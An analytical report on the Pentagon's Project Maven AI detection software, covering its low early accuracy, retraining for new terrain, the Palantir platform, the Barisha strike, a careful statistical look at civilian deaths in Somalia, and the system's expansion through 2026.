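By 2019 Shanahan was also giving a lower figure, admitting that Maven's accuracy was about 50-50 at first, according to the defence news site Breaking Defense. The article does not define accuracy either, but the project's former director now agreed with its first users, which makes it harder to believe the 80 percent figure described ordinary use. He had left Maven by then to set up the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which worked on AI projects for the whole department, and he was planning those projects around what had gone wrong at Maven.

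### Fielding early

In December 2017, within weeks of the deployment, Allen expected a hundred imitators across the military and thought they should copy Maven's way of working as well as its AI. In an ordinary defence acquisition, he wrote, separate organisations set the requirements, develop the technology, produce it and deploy it, each finishing before the next begins. Software bought this way often works badly and is out of date before it arrives. Maven's small team labelled data, built computing clusters, trained algorithms and collected users' comments at the same time, so it found out quickly when it was making a mistake.

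The deployment gave mixed support for the method. According to Allen, the users who commented on the early versions knew drone video from operations against ISIS in the Middle East. If the first site was in Somalia, much of their advice was about a different landscape and a different enemy. The method also needs people to keep using the software. Once the operators at Baledogle had disconnected it, their daily work no longer produced corrections for the engineers to learn from. The specialist who persuaded them to turn it back on probably helped the project more than the six quick refinements did.

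Shanahan likewise told Breaking Defense that users of even a decent algorithm become "cynical and disillusioned" if nobody updates it within six months. In 2019 the team was updating Maven more often than a year earlier, but still far less often than the almost daily pace possible in civilian software. That casts doubt on Gilmer's statement in 2018 that Booz Allen could already update the algorithms almost daily. Perhaps the engineers could produce a new version in a day but could not get it approved and installed that fast.

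The software spread despite its poor accuracy. Kraus writes that more than 60 sites were using it in 2018, at least eight of them in Afghanistan, and that the team was also applying algorithms to text, photographs, and video from security cameras and tethered balloons. Many potential users were still reluctant, and the head of the Air Force's Air Combat Command said publicly that he did not entirely trust Maven's analysis.

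A serious objection to fielding early is that Cukor put barely tested software into live wars, where other people bore the risk. Manson writes that in Somalia "the operational risks of messing up weren't as high". That was true for the project, but a driver whom an analyst mistakes for a fighter is in as much danger in Somalia as in Iraq.

The strength of the objection depends on how people used the software's output. Engineers have good reason to test a detector on live video, because haze, camera angles and unfamiliar scenery are hard to reproduce in a laboratory. This is fairly safe as long as nobody acts on the results, which seems to have been roughly the situation at Baledogle. It becomes dangerous when commanders rely on the detections, and the department has never published the score the software had to reach before they were allowed to do so.

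Some of the team thought waiting was the greater risk. In August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians. Maven had no part in it, and Kraus quotes a team member who argued that the ten would have lived if Google's resistance had not delayed the project. A Google engineer who had opposed the company's work on Maven told Manson that people always say AI will save lives but "don't really specify how". The Kabul strike is a weak example for Maven's defenders because American analysts had followed the car for hours and misjudged what the people in it were doing. An object detector that puts a box marked "vehicle" around the car would not have corrected them.

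### Getting the data

Shanahan said of Maven's data, "We thought it would be easier than it was." The military had tens of thousands of hours of video from real missions, but much of it was on tapes that team members had to collect in person, and units routinely discarded footage after a certain time. This makes it more plausible that the training footage was archived, as Government Executive described it.

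Public image collections were no substitute because they were too clean. A detector trained only on sharp pictures fails in smoke, haze and cloud. It also fails on objects that were rare in its training data. Shanahan gave the example of camels, which look strange from 10,000 feet. He said the team had also tried using a model trained on ordinary daylight video on infrared, which records heat, and it did not work.

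Labelling was slow for reasons that commercial companies don't face. Only American citizens with security clearances could look at the footage, and the team had to remove sensitive material and some very graphic scenes before contractors saw it. Intelligence analysts helped, but there were never enough of them. Manson told The Wire China that labelling is still a problem and that the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which now oversees part of Maven, has a $700 million contract for labelling alone. The contract is worth ten times Maven's first-year funding.

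### Building a screen of its own

Early users saw Maven's detections in whatever program they already used to watch drone video, which caused many of the technical problems that Shultz and Clarke describe. In 2018 Cukor began working with several organisations on a dedicated Maven program that would show video, maps, detections and other intelligence together. The organisations included the Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins University and Palantir, a data-analysis company whose software he had helped bring to American forces in Afghanistan in 2011.

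By Manson's account, Cukor would have preferred Google to build it. But thousands of Google employees protested when they learned of the company's work on Maven, and Google decided in 2018 not to renew its contract. Palantir was reluctant at first. It had not been interested in AI and wanted to analyze data, not design a graphical interface. A senior Palantir official told Manson that Cukor more or less forced the company to reconsider. Palantir's prototype beat the others and became the Maven Smart System.

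The Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which had been testing the system for targeting since 2020, used it to help the Ukrainians after Russia invaded in February 2022. The corps sent them "points of interest", a name meant to avoid suggesting that the United States was choosing targets. Each was a possible target with a time, an elevation and a slightly imprecise location. Kraus reports that the corps passed on 70 on some days and 267 on the busiest day.

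Later use supports this lesson more than any other, because the military adopted the platform far more widely than it had ever adopted the detector alone. But the platform's success is not good evidence that the detector works well. The platform also shows satellite pictures, radar and reports from people, so a commander may find it useful even when the detections are poor.

An officer with a convenient display and a long queue might be inclined to trust the algorithm too much. At 267 points a day, the corps was sending one about every five and a half minutes around the clock, and one officer described agreeing with the algorithm in a quick rhythm, "Accept. Accept. Accept." The operators at Baledogle were unlikely to trust the algorithm too much because its boxes had irritated them so badly.

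### Retraining for each place

The clearest technical lesson is that good results in one place are a poor guide to performance in the next. Maven's detectors did about as badly in Ukraine as they had in the Philippines, with accuracy of between 10 and 30 percent. If that figure is recall, the software missed at least seven of every ten objects it should have found. It failed to recognise tanks, and it couldn't tell an intact tank from one with its turret blown off, so it couldn't help judge whether a strike had worked.

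The remedy was the one the team had used in 2017. The military moved satellites to cover Ukraine, collected pictures of the Russian tanks lined up on the road to Kyiv and sent them to the companies that made the algorithms, which used the pictures to retrain their algorithms. The scores recovered, but the process took time. As Manson pointed out, the delay matters most in the opening days of a war, when fast targeting is most useful to a commander and the detector has been trained on the fewest local examples.

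Preparation helps only to a point. In 2023 the military began a large effort to collect images of Chinese ships before any war over Taiwan. It eventually had an algorithm that recognised a Chinese destroyer well enough to demonstrate to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Even so, Manson learned that accuracy was lower than anyone would want. On a boat with one camera, a splash of sea spray can interrupt the tracking.

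According to her book, the first generation of models also found objects in new terrain with less than 30 percent accuracy, and at times less than 10 percent. Nobody has tied these figures to Somalia specifically. But if the team had trained the first detector on video from the Middle East, Baledogle was new terrain, and accuracy in the first few days there may have been much lower than the 50 or 60 percent in the other accounts.

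### The Barisha strike

By October 2019 commanders were acting on Maven's detections. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) combines Manson's reporting with an earlier NPR investigation to describe a strike near Barisha, a village in north-western Syria. American special forces were raiding the compound of ISIS leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, and most of the surveillance was pointed there. Maven's software detected a vehicle that the people watching had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack.

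According to Shabibi, the vehicle was carrying three farm labourers home from an olive press about 300 metres from the raid. The attack killed two of them, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. The third, a father of five named Barakat, lost his right arm and some of the use of his left hand. The US military rejected his claim of harm. After NPR investigated, the Pentagon opened a second review but never released the results.

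The detector worked in the narrow sense that it found the vehicle, just as it had found the person in the bushes. But it could not tell who was inside, and someone had to decide that very quickly in the middle of a raid. If Barakat's account is right, a higher accuracy score would not have saved his friends, though a less sensitive detector might have, by missing the vehicle.

### Civilian deaths in Somalia

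Airwars and The Intercept jointly published Shabibi's investigation in November 2026. For Somalia, it uses Airwars' records of alleged American strikes to compare the two years before Maven arrived in December 2017 with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026), a summary of the investigation, gives the counts. The deaths per strike in the table are calculated from those counts.

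| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Share of strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in deaths came with the increase in strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. So about 35 of the 54 additional deaths would be expected from more strikes alone, and the other 19 come from the higher number of deaths per strike.

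The increase in the rate is less certain than the increase in the total. If one strike in the first period had killed ten more people, that period's rate would have been 0.55 instead of 0.39, higher than the second period's. The share of strikes that harmed civilians rose from roughly 9 in 64 to a little over 30 in 153. Even if the underlying risk had stayed the same, a gap that size would occur by chance about one time in four.

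In March 2017, President Donald Trump also declared parts of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", and reported strikes then rose sharply, according to Amnesty International's *The Hidden US War in Somalia*. Before that, the military needed near certainty that the target was present and that a strike would not harm civilians. The administration relaxed those rules and let lower-ranking commanders approve strikes, and the military used more private contractors. Looser rules could by themselves produce both more strikes and more deaths per strike.

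The order came nine months before Maven, so the "before" period in the comparison includes strikes under both the old and new rules, while the "after" period includes only strikes under the new ones. A fairer test would compare April to December 2017 with the following two years. Even then, Maven's arrival would not mark the start of its influence on strikes. The operators at Baledogle disconnected the software soon after it arrived, and no public source shows when, or whether, commanders in Somalia started to act on its detections.

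To isolate Maven's effect, researchers would need to compare strikes that used it with similar strikes that did not. The military itself may not know which strikes used it. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) quotes a spokesperson who said in March 2026 that the military had "no way of knowing" whether it had used AI in specific strikes. Shabibi's article calls it "nigh impossible" to establish the role of AI in enough cases to draw significant conclusions.

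The strike counts are also uncertain. New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* warns that several forces operate in Somalia and that broad counting criteria can attribute another country's strike to the United States. Narrow criteria can miss US strikes, because the United States has a history of passing off its covert strikes as someone else's. The death counts are minimums, so the true totals are probably higher in both periods.

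Shabibi's article argues that the rise in strikes is consistent with Maven's aims, which included finding more targets and acting on them faster, and that there is no evidence that AI reduced harm. Both points are fair, but these figures can't rule out a reduction either, because the totals could be the same if Maven had made each strike somewhat safer while the looser rules made each one more dangerous. A tool can also make individual strikes safer and still lead to more deaths if the number of strikes rises. If deaths per strike had fallen by a quarter from the earlier rate, 153 strikes would still have killed about 45 people, compared with 25 before.

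Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology was "critical to both deterrence, the avoidance of wars, and the protection of civilians", but gave no figures to support this. The statement is about Maven in general and has little bearing on Somalia in December 2017, before Palantir began work on its platform for the project.

### Maven in late 2026

Maven has grown a great deal since then. In 2024 Palantir won a five-year contract that would extend the Maven Smart System to thousands of users at five of the military's major commands, according to *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024). In 2025 NATO bought its own version and the Pentagon raised the contract's ceiling to more than $1 billion. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that the number of users rose from about 50,000 in January 2026 to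 over 100,000 in September, largely because of the war with Iran. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said Maven had helped the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of that war, or about 340 a day, but did not say how many of them an object detector had found. The system has also replaced "six, eight, ten" older programs for analysing data, according to *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026). In March the deputy defense secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered the department to make it a program of record, with its own regular funding, by the end of September. The Marine Corps expanded its licences on 1 October and has opened the system to all of its commands.
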